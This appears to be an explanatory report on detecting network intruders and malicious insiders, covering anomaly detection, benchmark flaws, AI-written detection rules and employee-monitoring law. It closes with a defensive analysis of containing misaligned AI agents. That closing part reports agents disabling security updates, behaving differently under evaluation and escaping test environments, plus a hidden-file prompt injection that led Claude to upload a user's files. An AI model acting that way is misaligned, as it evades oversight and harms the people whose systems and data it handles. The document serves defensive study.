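*AegisUI* used a network that compressed 18 features into eight units and then rebuilt them. It set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of rebuilding errors on harmless training data, so about one harmless item in twenty should set off an alarm. With only four units, the network rebuilt even harmless inputs too poorly for any threshold to be useful.

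*A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) compares both methods on the same traffic from internet-connected devices. The isolation forest flagged 88% of about four million attack records and 20% of about one million harmless ones. The autoencoder flagged 95% of the attacks and 35% of the harmless records. The paper favours the autoencoder, partly because its accuracy was 0.89 against the isolation forest's 0.88. But four fifths of the test records were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.80. On a real network, where almost all traffic is harmless, the autoencoder's extra false alarms would matter far more.

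Papers on these methods tend to be cautious about claiming that they catch new attacks. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) says that detectors trained on harmless traffic can find new attacks "in principle", and *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) says they can "theoretically". The second paper notes that simple detectors, which measure how far a session is from the average harmless one, depend on a choice of distance measure that often fails to carry over to new attacks. Attackers can also adapt, and *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which manipulated traffic fooled autoencoders. Normal activity also changes, for example when staff start using AI tools. AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026,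 and 94.1% of them were noise, according to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026).

### Order and connections

Everything so far treats a session as a bag of numbers. The intruder at the valve maker signed in, looked for administrator accounts and opened a remote desktop on a server. Administrators do all of those things, though seldom in that order on a purchasing clerk's laptop. A sequence model, such as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), keeps a running summary of what has happened and estimates how likely each next event is. The surprise of a whole session is then

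$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{P(e_t \mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})}$$

where $e_t$ is the event at step $t$. This applies the correction from the backup example at every step, with no assumption that events are independent. In practice a model remembers only so much. An intruder who waits a week between steps may fall outside its memory, and people whose work varies a lot are hard to predict in any case.

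A provenance graph handles long gaps better. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its links record what affected what. Suppose a script on the clerk's laptop starts Python, Python reads the browser's stored passwords, and the same process connects to an address abroad. These three events are neighbours in the graph, even though thousands of others may separate them in the log. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) explains that graphs are attractive because they let a detector follow an attack over several steps. Detectors often analyse these graphs with a graph neural network, which gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of its neighbours.

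Two research systems, Velox and Orthrus, learn by guessing the type of each link, such as whether a process read a file or wrote to it. They train only on harmless activity, so a bad guess suggests something unusual. A node's score is the error of the worst guess among its links, and the system raises an alarm if that score is higher than every score from a harmless trial period. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) point out in *Where the Numbers Come From* that, if harmless activity doesn't change, a new harmless node has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of scoring higher than all $N$ trial nodes. The size of the trial therefore sets the false alarm rate, without anyone choosing that rate. In one example, using only part of the trial data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464.

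Published results for graph detectors look excellent, and Moon and colleagues examined what they mean. ThreaTrace reports a precision of 93.8%, but only seven of its 994 alarms on a standard data set were on nodes that its own answer key marks as part of the attack, a precision of 0.7%. The published scoring method counts an attack node as found if an alarm lies within two links of it, and ignores false alarms that are equally close. It therefore turns 994 alarms into 12,847 successes out of 13,690. The remaining 843 are alarms more than two links from the attack.

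An alarm near an attack can still help an analyst, who will check the activity around it. But an alarm's closeness to an attack is weak evidence that the detector detected any part of the attack. Moon and colleagues examined the false alarms of a corrected version of Velox and found that both these and comparable harmless nodes were often close to the attack.

They also found that four of the nine systems whose code they inspected used the test answers to choose a model or its settings. In the four configurations where they measured the effect, choosing the model without the answers lowered its score on a precision measure by 0.16 to 0.33. The detectors kept the same ranking, so the research may still help in choosing between designs, but it is a poor guide to how well any of them would do at the valve maker.

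### Joining weak signals into one incident

The valve maker's administrator saw one alert, took it for routine malware and closed the ticket. That was a reasonable guess from the alert alone, but it would have looked very different alongside a foreign sign-in three hours earlier and a remote desktop session on the directory server. Microsoft (2026) considers sharing and joining signals one of the most valuable things under a defender's control, because some attacks don't show up in endpoint, sign-in, cloud, email or network records when each is viewed separately.

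The arithmetic resembles the surprise score, but improves on it because the defender estimates how much more common each signal is during attacks than during ordinary work. Suppose the foreign sign-in, the malware alert and the remote desktop session are each eight times as common in attacks. None of them justifies waking anybody on its own. If they are independent, the three together are $8 \times 8 \times 8 = 512$ times as common in attacks. But the warning about the backup server applies here too. If two of the alerts come from different products that noticed the same sign-in, the correct figure is only 64, and a system that multiplies all three will overstate the evidence.

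The software also has to group related signals. The usual method links alerts that share an account, device, file or network address within a given period. Linking by account alone would lose track of the valve maker's intruder at 10:24 p.m., when he stopped using the clerk's account and took over the forgotten administrator's, but linking by device would connect the two alerts because they share a laptop. Elastic's AI-run intruder used eight identities over 16 days, so linking by account alone would have split one attack into eight seemingly minor anomalies.

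Darktrace, which sells anomaly detection, recorded about 125 alerts on 11 devices in three days during one intrusion that relied on built-in Windows tools. A small team could spend most of a week on that many alerts if they arrived separately. In a February 2025 case, Darktrace linked probable remote-control traffic, a suspicious download and unusual uploads at a South American public transport company into one incident. Its newer model, DIGEST, represents an incident as a graph that grows as events arrive, and combines a graph neural network with a sequence model. Darktrace trained it on incidents ranging from harmless administration to full ransomware attacks. The two cases are successes that Darktrace chose, so they don't show in how many attacks it failed to link the events.

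### Rules that AI writes

Much detection still relies on rules rather than a learned model of normal activity. Rules are saved searches that run over telemetry and raise an alert when something matches. A rule might look for Linux commands that pass instructions to the system's task scheduler, which attackers can use to run malicious code later. Like any signature, a rule catches only what somebody has thought to describe. Writing one has traditionally been slow, because an analyst has to read a report about a new attack, work out which records would show it, and then write and test the search.

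Language models are now fairly good at writing rules that detect attacks. To build *CTI-REALM*, a Microsoft benchmark, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran real attack techniques, based on 37 public reports, on isolated machines and saved the telemetry along with harmless background activity. An AI agent gets a description of what to detect, a library of the reports and a tool for searching the telemetry, and has up to 70 messages to produce a working rule. The quality of the rule counts for 65% of the score. Part of that is the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when precision $P$ and recall $R$ are both high. The remaining 35% is for sensible steps along the way, such as choosing a relevant report.

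Sixteen model configurations tested in early 2026 scored between 0.36 and 0.64, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The average score was 0.585 on Linux machines, 0.517 on Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) and 0.282 on Microsoft's cloud. All eight cloud tasks were hard and required joining several kinds of record, so the low cloud average could be due to the difficulty of the tasks, the platform, or both.

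Later systems did better. Microsoft has since tested Claude Mythos Preview, and its *CTI-REALM* now gives a top score of 0.685. In July 2026 Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reported 72.1% for a system that coordinates several agents. These scores include partial credit, so they don't show the share of attacks caught, although Sakana calls its figure a success rate and Microsoft Tech Community describes the 0.282 as a "28% success rate". Opus 4.6 earned 0.372 of the 0.65 available for the rule itself, or 57%.

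Taking away the threat reports lowered five leading models' quality scores for the finished rule by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their overall scores fell by 0.08 to 0.15, which Chakraborty and colleagues take as evidence that agents use the reports, but most of that drop is automatic because an agent with no reports gets zero for choosing one.

The grading seems sound on rule quality, which matters most. A language model marks part of each answer, and Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM* compares its marks with human ones on 20 samples. They agreed closely on rule quality (a correlation of 0.87) and less well on the choice of report (0.48). A bigger weakness is that each source holds only one to three days of records. A rule that raises no false alarms in three days on a test system could still raise one every month when the valve maker's accountants close the books.

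One way to improve a detection rule is to run the attack it is meant to catch. *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* (Botelho, 2026) describes how Chris Botelho, an engineer at the security company LimaCharlie, had Claude write eight rules from an analysis of one piece of malware, then release the malware on a rented machine. Four of the rules didn't fire. Claude investigated and revised them, and all eight fired on the next run. The machine cost about $0.36 to rent. The test shows that the rules catch that malware, but not how often they would fire on harmless programs. A product from Mars Security checks for such false alarms by running each new rule over 30 days of a customer's past records before switching it on, according to SC Media's *Mars Security launches real-time threat intelligence to detection platform* (2026).

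Mars says it turns a published warning into a detection rule within minutes, and Microsoft Tech Community gives a similar figure for AI agents, compared with hours or days for an analyst. Both have products to sell, but AI surely does speed up rule-writing. Bray and Frazier, who treat rules as hopelessly slow, overlook how this strengthens the case for detection. A rule that is ready minutes after the first report covers much of the time before a patch exists or is installed, and unlike a patch, it doesn't cut off the whole company's remote access for an hour. However, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that defensive agents often still need human approval.

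### How long intruders stay

Kutscher gives two figures for Mandiant's investigations that seem to conflict. In 2025 the victim was first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Better detection should leave intruders less time, but the median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14.

The first figure is mostly good news. Companies that found the intruder themselves had a median dwell time of nine days, compared with 25 for those that heard from an outsider such as the police, according to an article on longform.social. But the improvement came entirely from a fall in the share of intrusions that outsiders reported, from 43% to 34%. The share that attackers revealed themselves, usually in a ransom note, was 14% in 2025 and, by subtraction, about the same the year before. Companies are finding more intruders before outsiders do, but not necessarily before the damage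 is done. In ransomware cases the attacker was first to tell the victim 44% of the time, as Mandiant reports.

Kutscher thinks the longer dwell time probably reflects attackers getting better at evading defences. The mix of cases also affects the median. Mandiant handled many cases of espionage and of North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities, and both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. More cases like these will raise the overall median even if every company detects ordinary criminals as fast as before.

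Better detection can raise the median dwell time, because dwell time is measured only for intrusions that somebody has found. Suppose five known intrusions lasted 2, 4, 11, 20 and 30 days, with a median of 11. If improved monitoring uncovers a spy who has been inside for 400 days, the median rises to 15.5, although the defenders are better off. Nobody can tell from Mandiant's two numbers how much of the rise happened this way.

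The trend is clearer over a longer period. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to the same news summary of *M-Trends 2026*, and 10 days in 2023, according to Fixed Intel. Some of that fall is due to ransomware, whose operators announce themselves, and none of the figures separates the effect of machine learning from that of more staff or better records. Nine days is also too slow for an attack like the one on the valve maker, which was over in about 80 hours.

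## The case for watching insiders

The valve maker's intruder gave himself away by signing in from abroad and taking over other people's accounts. An engineer at the same company could have stolen the drawings far more easily. She has a valid account, works at her own desk and opens those drawings every week. Patching wouldn't stop her from copying them for a competitor, because she exploits no flaw. Her job allows nearly every step she takes, so only the amount she copies, the timing or the destination might look wrong.

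*Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) defines malicious insiders as current or former employees or trusted partners who abuse their authorised access. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) summarises the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's broader definition, which also covers people who do harm through negligence or accident, employees who collude with outsiders, and contractors or suppliers with access.

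A useful way to classify insiders for detection is as malicious, careless or impersonating. Malicious insiders mean to do harm and may try to hide it. Careless insiders hide nothing, but a programmer who pastes a password into shared code may make only that one mistake, with no earlier warning signs. Impersonators are outsiders who use an employee's account, like Anderson's masqueraders, or who were hired under someone else's name.

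Estimates of the damage insiders cause come mostly from interested parties. *INSIGHT-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) cites a Ponemon Institute figure of $17.4 million a year per organisation, from a report hosted by DTEX, which sells insider-monitoring software.

### Workers hired under false names

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and their wages help fund its government. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 US companies. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her home, so the workers appeared to be in the United States while operating them from overseas.

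This defeats the check that would have caught the valve maker's intruder, because the employer sees the laptop, password and location it expects. That helps explain the median dwell time of 122 days that Kutscher gives for these workers, though for much of that time the worker may just be doing the job. Comparing the account with its own past doesn't help, since the impostor has been using it from the first day. Comparing it with colleagues' accounts is more likely to work, for example if remote-control software runs on the laptop all day. Checking identities properly before hiring would be better still.

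### From sessions to a risk score

Behaviour analytics applies anomaly detection to each user, account or device. It starts by grouping records by person and dividing them into sessions, usually from sign-in to sign-out. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin describe each session with 35 features, such as how many times the person took a given action. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reports that detectors that combine data from sessions, days and weeks handle slow theft better.

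The software then works out a personal baseline, meaning what is normal for this person and how much it varies. If $\mu$ is the person's average for some feature and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a new value $x$ gets the score

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose an engineer who averages 40 downloads a day, with a standard deviation of 30, makes 400 in one day. The score is $(400-40)/30 = 12$. Such a day would practically never happen if downloads followed a normal curve, but real counts tend to have many quiet days and a few very busy ones. For any distribution, at most one day in 144 ($12^2$) can lie 12 or more standard deviations from the average. That limit still allows one such day in a working year, so a score of 12 is a good reason to investigate but weak proof of wrongdoing.

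The next score compares the engineer with a peer group, the members of the project the engineer joined last week. They average 350 downloads a day with a standard deviation of 100, so the engineer's score is $(400-350)/100 = 0.5$, which is quite ordinary. Both scores are correct. The engineer's behaviour has changed a great deal, and the new project explains the change.

The result depends on choosing the right peers. If the personnel records still list the engineer in the old department, the software will compare the 400 downloads with the wrong people's downloads and raise an alarm. The peer comparison can also hide theft, because someone on the busy project could steal 400 files every day without standing out.

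The software then combines many such signals into one risk score. *DMFI* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a session in which an employee signs in at 1:34 a.m., plugs in a device at 6:18, opens WikiLeaks at 6:26 and signs out two minutes later. One language model scores the text of each web page the employee visited, giving the WikiLeaks page 0.83 and the three others 0.21 or less. Another scores the sequence of actions at 0.93. A small neural network combines these scores into a risk of 0.91, above the alarm threshold of 0.5.

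Finally, a person reviews the case to find out whether the behaviour has an innocent explanation. The logs often don't show this. In the download example, one call to the project leader would settle the matter.

### The invented company behind the research

Kong and colleagues' employee is fictional, and the session comes from the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData made for a DARPA programme. Most research in this field relies on this dataset. Companies seldom release real logs because they are full of private and confidential information, so Glasser and Lindauer, who describe how the data was made, simulated about 500 days of sign-ins, emails, web visits, file copying and device use at a large organisation.

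Each simulated employee has a personality, a circle of friends and a level of job satisfaction that can change. When colleagues lose their jobs, for instance, satisfaction drops and the employee starts arriving late. The makers added a few crimes devised with counter-intelligence experts. In one, an employee looks for work with competitors and steals data on a thumb drive. In another, a system administrator uses a keylogger, which records typing, to steal a supervisor's password and send an alarming email to everyone.

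Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that they chose most of the dataset's settings without real data to guide them, and that the logs turned out much cleaner than real ones. Researchers can use the logs to check that a detector finds the people who use USB drives most, but not to learn whether those people are more likely to steal, because Glasser and Lindauer decided who in the simulated company steals and how.

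The text is especially artificial. Early versions built web pages and emails from words drawn at random from Wikipedia articles, and Glasser and Lindauer considered this text useful only for testing software that identifies topics. The WikiLeaks page in Kong and colleagues' example reads "spy bait bait distort evade". Yet Song and Zheng's detector relies on text most. Removing it cut precision on one version of the dataset from 96.3% to 67.5%, the largest drop from removing any kind of evidence. Because the text is so artificial, this result is very little evidence of whether reading employees' real emails would help.

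Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed 131 studies that used the dataset and found that nearly half used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 employees are malicious. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, which has 5 malicious employees among 4,000 and is probably closer to a real company. The reviewers call the resulting scores a "performance bubble".

Elbasheer and Akinfaderin's detector was much less precise when malicious users were rarer. In a test group from version 4.2, with 70 malicious users out of 100, it caught all 70 and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 98.6%. In a group from version 6.2, with 5 malicious users out of 125, it caught all 5 but raised seven false alarms, and precision fell to 41.7%. Even at the first test's false alarm rate, precision would have fallen to about 56%, because there were fewer malicious users to find. Malicious users were still far more common in the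 second group, at one in 25, than in the full version 6.2, where they are one in 800.

Song and Zheng's published figures can't all be right. They report a precision of 96.3%, a recall of 96.8% and an F1 score of 97.1%, but an F1 score always lies between precision and recall. They also report a false alarm rate of 4.8%. The dataset has more than 4,000 normal activities for each malicious one, so a detector with that rate would have a precision below 1% on the whole log.

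Researchers have tried to build better datasets. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes inserting fictional crimes into records of real people's activity, so at least the harmless activity is real. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) describes Chimera, in which language-model agents play both honest and dishonest employees. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on Chimera's data and 0.99 on CERT. Chimera is therefore harder, though its crimes are still invented.

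### Language models as investigators

A company that has never caught an insider has no examples to train a detector on. Language models could work "zero-shot", meaning without labelled examples, because they can already roughly recognise theft. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, August 2026) tested this approach on version 5.2 of the CERT data.

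Each person's activity is split into overlapping windows of ten events. One model gives each window 17 risk scores between 0 and 1, for things like USB use, after-hours activity and actions that don't fit the person's job. In some runs, it also receives the three most similar windows from the same person's recent past as a baseline. Another model processes the scores in order and labels each window harmless or malicious.

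The best combination had a recall of 94.5%, a precision of 48.6% and an F1 score of 64.1%. That F1 score is only one percentage point above the 63.1% that a program would get by flagging every window, because 4,410 of the 9,571 windows in the test were malicious. The Matthews correlation, which is zero for such a program and one for a perfect detector, was 0.146. All the windows also came from the 99 malicious employees, so the test can't measure how often the system would accuse an innocent employee.

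Personal history did help clear harmless behaviour. When the larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, did both jobs, the share of harmless windows it correctly passed rose from 13% to 33%. But the F1 score fell from 61.7% to 58.4%, because the system also missed more malicious windows. An employer might well accept that trade-off, since each false alarm can mean investigating an innocent person.

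*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) used a more realistic mix, with 4 threats among 385 log messages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o both found all four threats in each of three runs, but Claude also flagged 35 to 42 harmless messages per run, and GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174. Claude had an advantage because the researchers had used the same model to generate the messages. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

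| Study and test | Malicious share of test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, version 4.2 | 70% of users | 98.6% | 100% |
| Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, version 6.2 | 4% of users | 41.7% | 100% |
| Kong and colleagues, version 4.2 | about 20% of sessions | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| Alghamdi and colleagues, version 5.2 | 46% of windows | 48.6% | 94.5% |
| Gelman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% of messages | 9–10% | 100% |
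| Gelman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1% of messages | about 2% | 100% |

The tests measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. Recall is high in every test, but precision is very low in the one test where the threat rate was about 1%.

Flynt's benchmark, OrgForge-IT, is closer to an analyst's work. A program simulates 51 days at a company and controls every fact, so the records don't contradict one another. Language models write only the wording of messages and emails. Of the 2,904 records, 106 relate to misconduct and the other 96.4% are noise.

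Three employees misbehave. Jordan carelessly leaves a password in shared code. Tasha, who is disgruntled, looks through other departments' work and signs in at odd hours. Jax copies files in bulk, compresses them and moves the archive out over three days. He also phones a colleague, Chris, and tricks him into sharing access to his account.

In triage, each language model reads the records a week at a time and flags anyone with at least two warning signs. It then reads each flagged person's full history and gives a final verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat. The published scores cover only Tasha and Jax, because a careless insider's single mistake can't produce the two warning signs that triage requires. Flynt includes a separate scanner for exposed passwords but leaves it out of the ranking, and concludes that careless insiders need their own alarm threshold.

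All ten models caught both culprits, Tasha and Jax. In triage, eight models forwarded those two and Chris, who was innocent, which gave them an F1 score of 0.80. At the verdict, only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared Chris and scored 1.0. The others called him suspicious or a likely threat, despite good evidence in his favour. Someone had signed in to his account from an unfamiliar Mac on a home internet connection while he was working as usual on his own devices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted his normal sign-ins that day but still found him suspicious.

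Llama 3.3 70B sent 39 of the 48 innocent employees for investigation, yet its final score was 0.80, the same as most of the other models. A company that chose its detector by final score alone would not have known about these false alarms.

The Flynt result suggests that larger models trained for software work are better at clearing victims, but the difference between 0.80 and 1.0 is due to one fictional employee. The records also make the task easier than real logs would. They mark unfamiliar devices and give the number of minutes between Jax's call and the sign-in to Chris's account, which may be why every model linked the two.

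### Privacy, the law and unfair suspicion

The most obvious objection to monitoring is that people dislike being watched. Employees who think their employer reads everything may stop asking awkward questions, or move their work to private accounts the company can't see. Supporters reply that banks already record who opens which customer's file, and few people mind. That is a good argument for logging access to valuable files, but neither it nor the tests on invented text justify reading everyone's messages.

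Legal limits on monitoring staff vary by country. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a lawful basis for monitoring, to collect no more than they need and to tell staff what they collect. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. Companies usually rely on their legitimate interest in security instead, which they must weigh against employees' rights. The GDPR also restricts the use of software alone to make decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal, so the law is one reason to have a person review them. Some countries have additional rules. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

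The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind every EU country, ruled on such a case in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had dismissed an engineer after reading his private messages on a work account. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the company had warned him how extensive the monitoring would be.

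US law leaves employers much freer. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts interception but makes exceptions for consent and ordinary business use, so a notice in the staff handbook often does much to make monitoring lawful. Since May 2022, New York State has required private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to tell new employees in writing and get a signed or electronic acknowledgement. An international company may therefore be unable to use the same detector settings in every office.

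Unfair suspicion is harder to deal with, because an honest employee can look guilty in many ways. Parents who work after their children are in bed keep unusual hours, and new staff have no baseline for comparison. Someone collecting documents to report a crime to a regulator copies files much as a thief does. In the CERT data, job-hunting is part of a crime, though it is legal and very common. In OrgForge-IT, eight of the ten models counted a change of tone as evidence against both Tasha, whose messages had turned resentful, and Jax, whose messages were deliberately neutral. An innocent employee could therefore come under suspicion for either tone.

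Some researchers also factor in personality. Jurišić and Tomičić report that several studies raise the anomaly scores of people with "risk-prone personality profiles", using the personality traits supplied with the CERT data. But the makers of the data programmed personality to influence behaviour, so if the traits help a detector on this data, that only reflects their assumption. Used on real staff, such a detector could flag people because of their personality.

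The usual reply is that a person reviews each case before anything happens. Review helps only if the reviewer looks for innocent explanations as hard as for guilty ones, and Chris's case shows how easily a reviewer can fail to do so. A sensible reviewer would ask whether someone had stolen the account before asking what its owner was doing. It would also help to hide names until the evidence passes a threshold and to keep line managers from browsing the scores.

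### Limiting access and managing people well

A company can prevent much of the harm without judging anyone's behaviour. Carnegie Mellon, which made the CERT data, also publishes the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (seventh edition, 2022). The guide recommends least privilege, separation of duties (so that no one can complete a sensitive action alone) and prompt removal of access when people leave, as well as monitoring staff and establishing what is normal.

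These limits work against all three kinds of insider. If the engineer's account can open only the drawings for her current project, she can't steal the rest, lose them by accident or expose them when somebody steals her password. A worker hired under a false name can take only what the job requires. If a colleague must approve changes to important systems, a resentful administrator can do less damage alone.

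The guide also recommends that employers deal with grievances early, reduce stress and give people reasons to be loyal. In one CERT scenario, an employee angry about layoffs uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain. A manager who had handled the layoffs decently might have prevented the upload, rather than relying on a detector to catch it, and would not have needed to read anyone's email. But good management won't stop a spy or someone in serious debt, and its effects are hard to measure.

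Access limits have gaps too, because people who can't open a file they need may find a way round the rules. Some jobs also need broad access, and an engineer has to be able to open her own project's drawings. Monitoring makes most sense for the risks that access limits can't remove, such as bulk copying of the most valuable files and misuse of administrator accounts. Limiting it to these would cover fewer people and less of their lives, making it easier to justify to staff and to a court.

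Access limits should still come first, because people can't copy a drawing that their account can't open. Published tests haven't established how many real insiders any of these detectors would catch. Access limits also apply to an AI agent with its own account, while good management is much less useful for such an agent.

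## The case that security engineering can contain a misaligned agent

Companies limit what employees can access partly because they can't be certain of anyone's intentions. Some security researchers would do the same with AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by using tools over many steps. An agent can be misaligned without having malicious aims. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because installing them requires a restart.

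Nobody can yet guarantee that a model has the aims its makers intended. The argument for containment is supposed to work anyway:

1. An agent affects the world only through accounts, networks and tools. The model itself produces text, which other software turns into commands, file changes and web requests.
2. Whoever runs that software can limit and record what it does.
3. Serious harm takes several steps, and the operator can deny or notice each of them.
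4. The operator can therefore bound the harm without first making the agent's aims trustworthy.

To steal customer records, for example, a coding agent would have to find the database, get a password for it, copy the records, send them out of the company and avoid attention until it had finished. But some harm takes only a single command, such as deleting a live database. The argument therefore works only if the operator has already barred the agent from such actions or made them subject to approval.

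### How far its supporters go

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They would rather stop capable systems from gaining power, whereas much alignment research aims to make such systems use power well, on the assumption that they will gain it. Their tools include least privilege, audits, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They compare this approach to defending against phishing, where the best defences are email filters and browser warnings, not restrictions on writing emails.

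Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that this would hold against any possible AI. They assume that AI won't be much more capable than people who have AI to help them, and say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. They also expect companies to try a system on unimportant work first, so that one with bad judgement fails early. Such trials are less reassuring if the system behaves well only while they last, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. After agents escaped their test environments in 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offered a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

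Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give containment a smaller role in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They want first to train a model with the right aims, and they treat security as a second line of defence in case that fails. For this second line, they treat the model as an "untrusted insider", with its own identity, limited access and monitoring. They plan for AI as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. They call their thinking on security "particularly tentative" and expect AI systems to escape ordinary sandboxes eventually.

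*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. A reference monitor, software outside the model, checks each action the agent requests against a written policy before allowing it. The monitor blocks a forbidden action whether the agent is misaligned, mistaken or following instructions hidden in a web page. However, the paper's eleven case studies all involve outside attackers, and the paper leaves aside existential risk. It also describes as unsolved the problem of writing a policy that captures what people really want.

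Other researchers assume that the model may be hostile. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes Guillotine, a software design by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali. It would hold a powerful model on hardware cut off from networks, with fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant.

Industry and governments have adopted much of this thinking. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, counts misaligned actions and insider threats among the risks of agents in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want companies to secure them within their existing frameworks. But they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests limited confidence in the safeguards.

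### A coding agent at the valve maker

Suppose the valve maker uses an agent to fix bugs in its online ordering system. The agent reads and changes the code, downloads packages (code written by others), runs tests and submits each change to a programmer. Suppose also that the agent is misaligned in a way nobody has noticed, and would copy the customer database to an outside server if it could.

Under least privilege, the agent gets its own account, which can change the ordering system's code but can't open the payroll, the valve drawings or the live customer database. It runs its tests on made-up customer records. Shah and colleagues point out that limits on agents can be tighter than limits on staff, because an agent's job is narrower. A coding agent might manage with permission only to read the internet and write to a few approved sites, a restriction that wouldn't be practical for a human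 programmer.

Permissions also have to cover what the agent does with whatever it can access. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

Choosing permissions is harder for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list what it needs in advance. With a language model, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) puts it, "there is no program", only whatever task the user describes. An agent fixing a bug in the ordering system may find that the fault is in the code that prints delivery labels, and someone then has to widen its access. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

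To submit its changes, the agent has to prove its identity to the server that stores the code. A misaligned agent could save a permanent password and use it later, so the company issues a token that works for one session and one purpose. It is safer still to keep the credential outside the agent's environment, where a gateway adds it to each request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a related arrangement in Cowork, its agent for office work, in which the user's passwords stay on the host computer and the agent's environment receives only a limited token for that session. Revoking the token doesn't affect the user's own login.

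The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. A strong kind of sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. If the valve maker puts only the ordering system's code inside, an agent searching the virtual machine for customer records will find none. But this isolation also keeps defenders from seeing what the agent does. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic now lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

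The sandbox refuses all outgoing connections by default. The agent needs packages, so the IT department puts the site that supplies them on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now treats an allowlist as permission to use every function the listed sites offer. It learned this when hidden instructions in a file made Claude upload a user's files to a stranger's Anthropic account, through an address that Cowork had to be able to reach. The valve maker should therefore allow downloads from the package site but not uploads. It should also restrict name lookups, the requests that turn a web address into a numerical one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that sent secrets out of a programmer's machine inside such lookups.

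Information flow control goes further by labelling data and tracking where it goes. Anything derived from customer records would carry a "customer" label, and the gateway would block it from leaving. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so for now it is safest to give its output every label on its input. Before long nearly everything the agent writes carries the "customer" label, including harmless code, and the gateway can no longer use the label to decide what to block.

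Some actions, such as paying a supplier, are irreversible, so a person should approve them first. But asking for approval too often defeats the purpose. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, paid less attention to approval requests as they mounted up. Users approved about 93% of requests, though that figure alone proves little, since most requests were presumably harmless. Running commands in a sandbox cut requests by 84%. The valve maker could likewise let the agent work freely inside the sandbox and require approval only when a change goes live.

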